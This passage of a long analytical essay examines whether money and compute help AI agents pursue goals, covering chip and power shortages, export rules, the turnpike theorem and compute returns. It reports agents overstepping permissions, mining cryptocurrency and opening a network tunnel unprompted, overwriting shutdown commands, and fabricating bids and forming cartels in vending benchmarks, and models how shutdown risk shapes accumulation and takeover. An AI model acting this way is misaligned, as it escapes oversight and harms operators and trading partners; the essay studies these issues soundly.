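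Reports differ on how much of SK Hynix's future memory capacity is still unsold. Faisal reports that the company is sold out through 2029, while *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, a Czech report from Root.cz on the same quarterly results, says long-term agreements cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both could be true if Faisal's claim includes commitments looser than long-term agreements. In either case, a buyer with a billion dollars today may get less memory than one who signed a contract for the same amount a year ago.

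High prices lead companies to make more memory, but slowly. A new plant takes three to five years to reach full production, according to HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the shortage. Meanwhile, manufacturers can switch existing lines to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, but each unit takes up as much capacity as at least three units of ordinary memory. HK01 also cites industry figures showing that shipments of personal computers fell by more than a fifth in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because more expensive memory had raised their prices. Together, buyers of AI chips are large enough to raise memory prices, so people buying laptops pay more too.

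The theorem prover is still a small buyer, since it rents only a few hundred chip-hours. It pays more because of the shortage, but it doesn't need to reserve factory capacity.

Even a buyer that gets its chips may be unable to run them. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of racks of Nvidia GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI computation, in August 2026 and around $3 billion worth every month after that, according to internal emails that *Business Insider* reviewed. Some of its data centres lacked the electricity to run them, so it put part of the equipment in warehouses. The industry calls such chips "dark GPUs" (Singh 2026, *What are dark GPUs*). Amazon had no trouble turning its money into chips, but the stored chips could not produce any computation until the power arrived.

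The shortage of electricity is partly a matter of location. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it to them. Kilowatt-hours are as interchangeable as dollars, but one in the wrong state is useless to a data centre until somebody builds a line to carry it. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* cites International Energy Agency estimates that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete and that transmission works can take three to five times longer.

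Companies with enough money can partly avoid the grid. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic, an AI company, is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines to power new sites directly. The turbines leave Anthropic dependent on the price of gas, and other builders are short of turbines too.

Money is less useful for getting past regulators, because permits often take influence, which money buys much less reliably than it buys turbines. The Week's *Data centers*, a digest of press coverage from October 2026, reports that New Mexico state officials blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a large Oracle data centre project. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimated that only half of the planned data centre capacity might be built in the near term.

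### Buyers whom sellers may not or will not serve

The usefulness of a dollar can depend on who is spending it. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. For some years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), official guidance had treated the supply of computing capacity as a service outside the export rules. Renting a chip in Malaysia is nearly as good for a company's calculations as owning one in Shanghai, so the ban on buying limited Chinese companies much less than it seemed to.

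In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted renting as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. TechCrunch estimates that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

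Smaller rentals fall below the threshold, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see. But above the threshold, the same sum no longer buys a Chinese company what it buys a Texan one. The rule also requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, which an AI agent buying compute on its own account might find difficult to establish.

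The threshold assumes that regulators can add chips together, but how well one chip replaces another depends on the job. The H100 and the H200 have the same peak processing speed, but the H200 has considerably more memory, which helps with large models. A buyer that switches manufacturers may have to rewrite its software. If the theorem prover runs thousands of small, independent searches, it can use almost any chips at any number of sites. A company training one large model needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so the same number of scattered chips would be of little use to it.

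Sellers sometimes refuse customers they could legally serve. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company that makes Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. Cursor offered its users AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI did not complain about the price, but said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before.

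OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. SpaceX could buy Cursor, but OpenAI had not agreed to serve SpaceX. Many valuable contracts name a particular customer and are not fungible even in the narrow sense, since a new holder may not be able to use them on the same terms.

The refusal would probably have done limited harm. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that, according to Cursor's chief executive, OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its user traffic. Users could also still have reached the models with their own OpenAI accounts or through other cloud providers. A buyer can manage without one seller if others offer something similar, but it has a much bigger problem if all the sellers refuse, or if the only seller does.

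The refusal did not last, either. OpenAI extended the access beyond November and announced a new agreement on 2 December (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build, as Cursor is now called, adds OpenAI's most capable ones, and strengthens protections over how SpaceX may use them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centre capacity to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. These guesses are unconfirmed, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI set aside its distrust for the money or because of the better contract terms.

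### Hiring people

An agent can also use money to hire people with skills it lacks. The theorem prover might hire mathematicians, provided they agree to work for it.

Some people turn down job offers even when the sums are enormous. In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down an offer from Meta that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed the newspaper's description of the offer. Two months later, Tulloch joined Meta. Outsiders don't know what changed his mind, so his case doesn't settle whether everyone can be hired for enough money. It does show that an offer far beyond what nearly anyone earns may fail to hire a particular person at a particular time.

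The most sought-after researchers tend to be well paid already, so extra money changes their lives less than it would change most people's, and they may care more about what they work on and with whom. A buyer also has less control over a person than over a machine, because it can only pay for the person's time, and the person can leave.

Higher pay also does little to increase the number of experts in the short run, because training one takes years. When one company outbids another for a researcher, it gains roughly what its rival loses, which suits a company that wants to beat that rival. But if the theorem prover wants its theorems proved and doesn't care who proves them, hiring a mathematician who was already working on them elsewhere would hardly help. It would do better to spend the money on training new mathematicians or freeing existing ones from other duties.

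### Money without an economy

In all these cases, somebody could still sell the agent what it needs, but some scenarios about advanced AI have no sellers. If an agent displaced the human economy, taking over the mines, power stations and factories, people would have nothing left to sell it. Its dollars would then be as useless as banknotes on the uninhabited island, while energy, matter and chips would keep their physical uses.

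Money might lose its value before that point. A shopkeeper accepts dollars because she expects other people to accept them from her later. If everybody knew that dollars would be worthless on a certain day, nobody would accept them the day before, so nobody would accept them the day before that, and so on. In practice nobody would know the date, and money would probably keep circulating for a while. An agent that expected to displace the economy would therefore have a reason to spend its money early, on things with physical uses.

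If many AI agents took over from people and each owned separate things, they would have the same reason to trade as anyone else, since one might have spare energy and another spare chips. Some form of money would probably survive among them, though it need not be dollars. A singleton would have no use for money because it would have no one to trade with. It would still have to divide energy between its factories and its computers, but it could do so directly, as a firm moves parts between departments without paying for them.

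Compute depends more on a working economy than energy or matter does, because chips wear out and making new ones requires specialized plants, a long chain of suppliers and many skilled people. One of SK Hynix's new memory plants will cost $13 billion and is not due to open until 2030, according to Root.cz. An agent that displaced the economy before it could do all this work itself would have fewer working chips every year. Until it could do the work, it would have a strong reason to keep its suppliers in business and to keep earning the money to pay them.

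## Gathering resources first and using them later

An agent with no one to trade with still has to decide how much of its steel and energy to use for its goal and how much to use for making more steel and energy. It cannot settle this with a loan, as Fisher's two owners did, because it has no one to borrow from. Economists have studied this choice for whole economies and found that, if the planning period is long enough, planners with quite different final goals should do almost the same thing for most of it.

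### The turnpike theorem

Paul Samuelson conjectured the result in 1949 and published it with Robert Dorfman and Robert Solow in their 1958 book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. They compared it to a journey near a turnpike, an American toll road. Between two neighbouring towns, the best route may use only minor roads. On a long enough journey, it is best to drive to the turnpike, stay on it, and leave it near the destination, even though this adds some miles at each end. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) traces the idea back to work by Frank Ramsey in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938.

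An imaginary economy has 100 tonnes of steel and 300 tonnes of coal. Making a tonne of steel takes a year and uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel and 0.9 tonnes of coal. Making a tonne of coal also takes a year and uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel and 0.2 tonnes of coal. Anything left idle for a year is lost. If the economy makes 200 tonnes of steel and 600 tonnes of coal, it uses exactly what it has and ends the year with twice as much of both. It can then double them again the next year. An economy that kept any other ratio of steel to coal could not keep growing this fast.

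Suppose the paperclip maker runs this economy and wants as much steel as possible in ten years. If it makes only steel in the first year, it gets 333 tonnes, has no coal left, and can never make anything again. If it instead doubles both stocks every year for eight years, spends the ninth building up the extra coal that steelmaking needs, and makes only steel in the tenth, it gets about 197,000 tonnes. The theorem prover wants coal to generate electricity for its computers. It should double both stocks for the same eight years, shift towards steel in the ninth, and make only coal in the tenth, which gives it about 591,000 tonnes.

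These plans can hardly be improved. If a tonne of steel is worth 3 and a tonne of coal is worth 1, the materials for a tonne of steel are worth 1.5 and those for a tonne of coal are worth 0.5. Each process doubles the value of its materials, so the stock's value can at most double each year. The starting stock is worth 600, so after ten years it can be worth at most 614,400, which is 204,800 tonnes of steel or 614,400 tonnes of coal. An agent that strays from the one-to-three mix either leaves materials idle at once or has to stray further each year until some are left idle.

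In this economy, the agents take two or three years to leave the fast path, however long they have been on it. With a hundred years instead of ten, they would act alike for about 97 of them. Faulwasser and Grüne define this property generally. For any tolerance ε, the best path spends at most a total time ν(ε) further than ε from the turnpike, and ν(ε) is the same for every starting point and deadline.

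Lionel McKenzie later distinguished several versions of the turnpike theorem, which Khan and Piazza describe in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (2009). In the version closest to instrumental convergence, plans that start from the same stocks but aim at different final stocks are similar in the early years. In Samuelson's original version, the plans may differ in the early and late years and are similar in the middle.

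This theorem is a precise form of the claim that accumulation doesn't depend on the final goal. It holds without a random draw of utility functions or a market. It applies to AI only by analogy, because it describes a planner who controls an entire economy and knows how everything in it works. That planner is somewhat like Bostrom's singleton but unlike a software agent with a budget and an operator.

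The assumptions also exclude many cases. Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, first published in 1961, proved a version for a planner who cares only about the final state. The economy is closed, doubling the inputs always doubles the output, and no fixed resource such as land or ore limits production. One of the two further conditions Radner singled out as most restrictive is that the planner's preferences are homogeneous, which roughly means that the planner ranks mixes of goods the same way at any scale and always wants more. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips fails this condition.

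The other is that balanced growth is the only direction that breaks even at the right prices, while every other direction makes a loss. Without some such condition, two quite separate industries might grow equally fast, and two agents could spend the whole period accumulating different things. (The steel and coal economy breaks Radner's condition, since both processes earn the same return. Idle materials keep its planners on the path instead.)

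If growth has a limit, agents with different goals may still behave alike, but not by accumulating resources. Khan and Piazza study a forest on a fixed area of land. A planner who must eventually return the forest exactly as it was should still, given enough time, keep it near the mix of tree ages that gives the largest sustainable yield of timber for most of the period. Planners with different instructions about the final forest would do the same in the middle of the period, and none of them would acquire more forest.

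### How long is long enough

A simpler model, with one resource and no economy around it, gives actual dates. Suppose an agent starts with one unit of computing equipment. If it rents the equipment out and buys more with the proceeds, its stock grows continuously at 20% a year. If it puts the equipment to work on its goal, each unit yields one unit of progress a year and the stock stays the same. An agent that gathers for *s* years and then works until a deadline *T* makes progress of

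e^(0.2*s*) × (*T* − *s*).

If the agent delays work slightly with *t* years left, it loses the progress it would have made during the delay but has more equipment for the remaining time. It gains 0.2*t* units of progress for each unit it loses, so waiting is better as long as more than five years remain (1 divided by the growth rate of 0.2). At 50% growth, the agent should start work two years before the deadline, and at 5% growth, twenty years before.

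| Deadline | Best time to gather | Progress with the best plan | Progress with no gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 years | 5 | 5 |
| 10 years | 5 years | 14 | 10 |
| 20 years | 15 years | 100 | 20 |
| 40 years | 35 years | 5,483 | 40 |

Gathering resources first brings very large gains over forty years and none over five. The rows differ only in the goal's deadline.

Some goals require a fixed amount of work and have no deadline. Suppose the agent needs 10 units of progress as soon as possible. Working from the start takes ten years. If the agent first gathers for about three and a half years, until its stock of equipment has doubled, it can do the work in five more and finish in about eight and a half. If the job needs 5 units or fewer, gathering only causes delay. A limited goal can therefore justify gathering, but only a limited amount, in this case one extra unit of equipment.

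Agents may also care less about progress the later it comes. Economists represent this with a *discount rate*, the rate at which progress loses value as it moves into the future. A risk of losing everything has the same effect, since an agent that its operator may shut down cannot count on next year's work. If the combined rate is *d*, and *d* is below 20%, the agent should stop gathering when the time left is

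(1 ÷ *d*) × ln(0.2 ÷ (0.2 − *d*)).

That is about 6.9 years at a rate of 10%, 9.2 years at 15% and 15.8 years at 19%. At 20% or more, the agent should never gather, however distant its deadline, because the value of progress falls at least as fast as the stock grows. An agent reaches 20% if, for example, it has a 12% yearly risk of being shut down and discounts the future by another 8%.

Sometimes the gathering itself causes the risk. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), acquiring resources may provoke responses that make it less worthwhile. If operators shut down an agent at a rate of 10% a year while it gathers resources, but leave it alone while it works on its goal, an agent with a twenty-year deadline should gather for ten years rather than fifteen. It can then expect about 27 units of progress, compared with 100 without the shutdown risk and 20 if it never gathers.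 Close supervision can therefore remove most of the reason to accumulate without changing the agent's goals. But if wealth makes the agent harder to shut down, the agent has more reason to gather, which was Hobbes's point about power.

The model breaks down if the agent has no deadline and discounts at less than 20%, because one more year of gathering always looks worthwhile and the agent never starts work. No real stock grows at 20% forever, so it seems sensible for such an agent to start work once growth has slowed to its discount rate.

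Discounting also matters for whole economies. Turnpike theorems for planners who value consumption along the way mostly assume a lot of patience. Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio showed in the 1980s that almost any smooth rule for choosing next year's stocks, including rules that lead to chaotic ups and downs, is optimal for some planner who is impatient enough. Impatient agents therefore have no common path. But Ramsey conjectured, and Robert Becker later proved for a simple model, that when households differ in patience, the most patient ones end up owning all the capital. If something similar held for AI agents, knowing what proportion of them wanted to accumulate would be little help in predicting who would eventually hold the resources.

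### A step in a task, or accumulation without end

In this model, most tasks people give AI agents today are too short for gathering resources first to be worthwhile. For an eight-hour task, gathering would need a steady return of more than 12.5% an hour to be worth starting. Gallow's agent, which wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, has even less reason to start a business first.

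Acquiring something once for a task is different from open-ended accumulation. Suppose an agent has an hour to finish a calculation and can spend five minutes getting a second computer as good as its own. It then gets 110 minutes of computing done instead of 60. The task determines how much the agent needs, and once it has that much it goes back to work. In open-ended accumulation, the agent uses what it gets to acquire more, and no amount is enough. The long rows of the table are about accumulation, as are the arguments that AI systems might end up with most of the world's resources.

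It may not be clear from an incident report which of the two happened. It helps to know whether the amount an agent took was related to its task, and whether it kept taking more after it had enough. Whether the agent had permission is a separate question, because an agent can steal a computer that it needs for its task.

### What agents gather when nobody asks them to

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI models would take more than a task required. Seven models were each given the job of looking after a Linux computer in a sealed test environment. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model could complete every task with modest permissions, but taking more might seem useful. For example, a task might ask for a new user account with limited rights, and a model would overstep if it also gave itself unlimited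 rights.

Some runs included a threat to terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests, some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, some included both, and some included neither. There were ten runs of each kind for each model, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another AI model read the records, flagged anything a model did beyond what its task required, and sorted it into categories such as resisting shutdown or acquiring resources.

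The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resource acquisition on its own averaged 0.87% before correction. The threat did not increase the share of tasks flagged, which was 1% under the threat alone and 2% with neither the threat nor the warning, though the difference is only about seven tasks.

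Two details make even these small numbers weaker evidence of a drive to gather resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest partly because it kept starting the next task in the queue before anyone had assigned it, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to confusion rather than strategy. It was also the model they used as the judge. However, the numbers may be too low, because the researchers tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, and they checked only a sample of the tasks that it passed as harmless.

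They acknowledge that the runs may have been too short for instrumental convergence to show up, and the invest-or-use model supports this. Even a ruthless agent has little reason to accumulate resources over ten short tasks, so it might also have scored close to zero. The results are better evidence that these models rarely take resources carelessly than that they would leave resources alone over a year. Flagged behaviour was also much more common on tasks where a model took 16 to 20 turns (8.7%) than on those it finished within five (1.0%), although this pattern was clear in only some of the models.

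Agents seem much less restrained about information. The benchmark *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tests what agents look at while working on an answer, rather than what they put in it. All the agents tested collected too much, often including sensitive information that their tasks didn't require. Reading one more file takes an agent almost no effort, so it has little reason to hold back unless it cares about privacy. Over-collection is a problem for the people in the files, but it is weak evidence of accumulation, which would require the agent to keep the information and use it to get more.

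Many experiments on "power-seeking" don't measure whether models gather resources. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, points out that researchers often measure power-seeking as a model's tendency to escape human control or to beat an opponent by illegitimate means. In its examples, models that were losing at chess sometimes altered the board, and models working on math problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. These examples provide only a little evidence about whether AI systems will hoard money or chips.

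A more direct case comes from the training of an AI agent. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a forum post, quotes the agent's developers, who reported that it had used computers to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a network tunnel, a connection that gets round the usual restrictions. No prompt had asked for either. The developers called these actions "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

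This case is striking because mining turns computing power into money, as we would expect a resource-gathering agent to do. But it is an example of instrumental convergence only if the agent planned to use the money. If the agent could have spent the coins on its task, mining was a step towards completing it, though a badly chosen one if it slowed the task down. If it had nothing to buy, it may have stumbled on mining while trying out its tools. In either case, the agent misused its developers' computers.

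### What agents do when the goal is money

Other tests give an agent the goal of making money. They don't show whether it would seek money without being told to, but they show how well current systems gather resources and what methods they use.

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. They presented the benchmark partly as a test of the ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day to run the machine, ordered stock by email and set the prices. Its score was its net worth at the end, including unsold stock valued at what the model paid for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844.

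The averages don't show some odd behaviour in individual runs. Only one run by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with. In Claude's most profitable run, it kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storeroom, so much of its wealth was unsold goods. In Claude's shortest run, it tried to stock items that had not yet arrived, decided the business had failed, and attempted to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

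Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Only the bank balance counts at the end, whereas in the first version unsold stock counted as much as cash. An agent should therefore stop reordering and sell what it has as the year runs out.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 set a record in 2026 with an average of $11,182 in a competition where each model was told to make more money than the others. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. The model made up rival bids to put pressure on suppliers, broke agreements with other agents, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

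Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan by Claude Fable 5 to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale supplier, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Here the models treated one resource as a means to getting more, as Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. But the instructions made money the final goal, and at least one version told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. Andon Labs also notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely given up such tactics. Fable 5 came from the same developer, so the tactics must depend partly on how the developer trained each model, not only on how good the model is at business.

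Real shops have been harder for agents than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to put its models in charge of real kiosks. In one trial, at a newspaper's offices, one agent had $1,000 to run the kiosk and a second agent was its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon in financial ruin.

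*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger simulated business, based on the sales records of a Chinese vending company. Each model ran 20 machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It had to order goods three days ahead and pay 35 yuan for each visit to a machine. The study ran five models three times each and compared them with a simple program that followed standard rules for managing stock. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, finishing with about 309,000 yuan on average, compared with the program's 211,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan.

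Some of what looked like hoarding was poor planning. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 unexpired units of a product in its warehouse, had sold none for weeks, and ordered 80 more. Someone who saw only the warehouse might have thought the model wanted to stockpile.

In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew by less per day late in the simulation than early on. Changing conditions may account for part of this, and in DeepSeek's case extra spending on storage and visits offset most of the extra profit. But the set-up also prevents money from compounding as it does in the invest-or-use model. Each of the 20 machines holds at most 200 items, so the network holds 4,000, and the agent can't buy more machines. Once the machines are full of the right products at the right prices, the agent has no useful way to spend the rest of its cash.

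## How much progress each extra dollar or unit of compute adds

Once the 20 vending machines in Shi and colleagues' simulation were full, another thousand yuan barely helped the agent. For most goals, the benefit of extra money falls more gradually. Each extra dollar still helps, but less than the one before, which economists call *diminishing returns*. This happens partly because an agent spends its first dollars on whatever works best, and partly because it runs short of something else it needs that the money isn't buying.

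How fast the benefit of extra resources shrinks depends on the goal. The table shows three possible curves for an agent that makes 1 unit of progress with 1 unit of resources.

| Resources | Power law | Logarithmic | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 4.64 | 3 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 1.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 7 | just under 2 |

On this power law, progress is the cube root of resources, *R*, so multiplying resources by ten always multiplies progress by about 2.15. On the logarithmic curve, progress is 1 + log₁₀(*R*), so multiplying resources by ten always adds 1. On the capped curve, progress is 2*R* ÷ (1 + *R*), which approaches 2 as resources grow but never reaches it.

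The three curves are hard to tell apart at ten units. At a million units, the agent on the power law has made fifty times as much progress as the agent on the capped curve. So someone who has only seen an agent work with small amounts of money or compute can't safely predict how much progress it would make with a very large amount.

For some kinds of research, it is realistic to assume that output grows with the cube root of funding. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, a study of highly successful researchers at a top US research institution, estimated that a 1% increase in a scientist's total funding is associated with 0.33% more papers. At that rate, doubling the funding would mean about 26% more papers, with average quality about 7% lower. The estimate is based on ordinary differences in funding, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase.

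Diminishing returns also change the earlier calculation about gathering first and working later, which assumed that twice the equipment does twice the work. If the work done each year grows only with the cube root of the equipment, an agent whose equipment grows at 20% a year should stop gathering when fifteen years remain instead of five. With a twenty-year deadline, its best plan yields about 21 units of progress, compared with 100 in the original calculation and 20 for an agent that never gathers. With a forty-year deadline, the best plan yields about 79 units instead of 5,483.

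### Why research might follow a logarithm

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that the expected benefits of research should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. He started with a single problem of unknown difficulty. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts such problems with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard but whose cost we could estimate fairly well.

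Suppose the only information the theorem prover has is that a proof will take between ten and ten million chip-hours. It might reasonably give each of the six tenfold ranges the same probability. Raising its compute from 100 chip-hours to 1,000 then increases its chance of success by about 17 percentage points, and so does raising it from one million to ten million, though the second increase requires 10,000 times as many additional chip-hours.

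A field with many problems can produce the same curve. Suppose the theorem prover has thirty lemmas to prove. Ten need between 1 and 10 chip-hours each, ten need between 10 and 100, and ten need between 100 and 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If it starts with the lemmas that need the least compute, it needs about 40 chip-hours to prove ten lemmas, 430 to prove twenty and 4,340 to prove all thirty.

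The argument depends on that even spread. If each of the thirty lemmas took about 500 chip-hours, progress would be proportional to the compute used until the lemmas ran out. The chance of solving a single problem also can't keep growing logarithmically forever, because it can't rise above 100%.

### When the agent can add only one of two inputs

Extra resources sometimes add less and less progress even when plenty of easy work is left. A paperclip maker needs both wire and machines, so a hundred extra machines are useless if it has run out of wire.

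Economists often describe such cases with the *constant-elasticity production function*. If *K* is compute and *L* is labour, output is

[γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing firm will use σ% more compute per worker. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use its limit, *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

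The table gives output when the two weights are equal and labour stays at 1.

| Compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to the capped curve above, so even unlimited compute only doubles output. When σ = 2, compute substitutes for labour well enough that output keeps growing as compute increases.

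Any elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 limits how much output can grow from adding compute alone, but the limit may be too high to matter. With equal weights, unlimited compute multiplies output by 1.26 if σ is 0.25, by 2 if σ is 0.5, and by 512 if σ is 0.9.

The ceiling exists only because labour stays fixed. In this formula, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies output by ten, whatever the elasticity. An agent with money can buy whichever input is scarce, so it reaches the ceiling only when that input isn't for sale or when its supply grows slowly, as the supply of expert researchers does.

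### Compute and researchers in AI companies

Economists have tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research because it affects whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement without more chips. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a company can run many of them, but they may still need computers to test their ideas.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which suggests that compute replaces labour easily.

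But the largest models were growing at the same time, so testing an idea at close to full scale took more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers, human or artificial, contribute nothing without extra experiments.

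The data can't settle which estimate is right. There are 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training. They acknowledge that the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. The ratio itself is also in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs.

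When Whitfill and Wu priced compute differently in one robustness check, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, although only the lower estimate implies a ceiling on output. The difference may be small in practice, because 0.89 is only about one standard error from 1, and with equal weights it would put the ceiling at more than 300 times the starting output.

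Buying more compute to run AI researchers brings a company closer to the limit on its research output, but only more capable AI raises that limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited compute for running AI researchers raises research output to at most about 6 times what the human researchers would produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

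Tadepalli built the model this way because older models treat enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems implausible, which suggests that an agent can't always make up for a worse AI model by running more copies of it.

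Cunningham and colleagues estimate, without choosing an elasticity, that a company must get roughly 15% more research done for each point its models gain on an index of AI capabilities if progress is to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with Claude, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it released its coding agent. That is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return may be below 9%, though they also think the return is rising.

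On the same question, Tadepalli's simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability that one will happen. The two papers use different models and measures, but both find that the most important inputs are poorly known.

A smaller experiment suggests that extra money adds little once the easy improvements are gone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions.

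Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the branches within its reach, but a second robot of the same height reaches no higher. Under this model, spending on a given agent can buy only a limited amount of progress, and going further requires a more capable agent.

### What more compute has bought

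The best-known evidence on returns to compute comes from *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as a power of its size, data and compute. In 2022, a DeepMind team corrected the balance between model size and data, using a model called Chinchilla. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Chinchilla's was still the basic scaling law in 2026, but companies have published little about how returns scale in reinforcement learning, which is now much of how a text predictor is turned into a useful agent.

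Most buyers don't want text prediction itself, so how capability responds to compute is more useful to know. Cunningham and colleagues report that capability rises nearly logarithmically with compute across many orders of magnitude. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points on the capability index, slightly less than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

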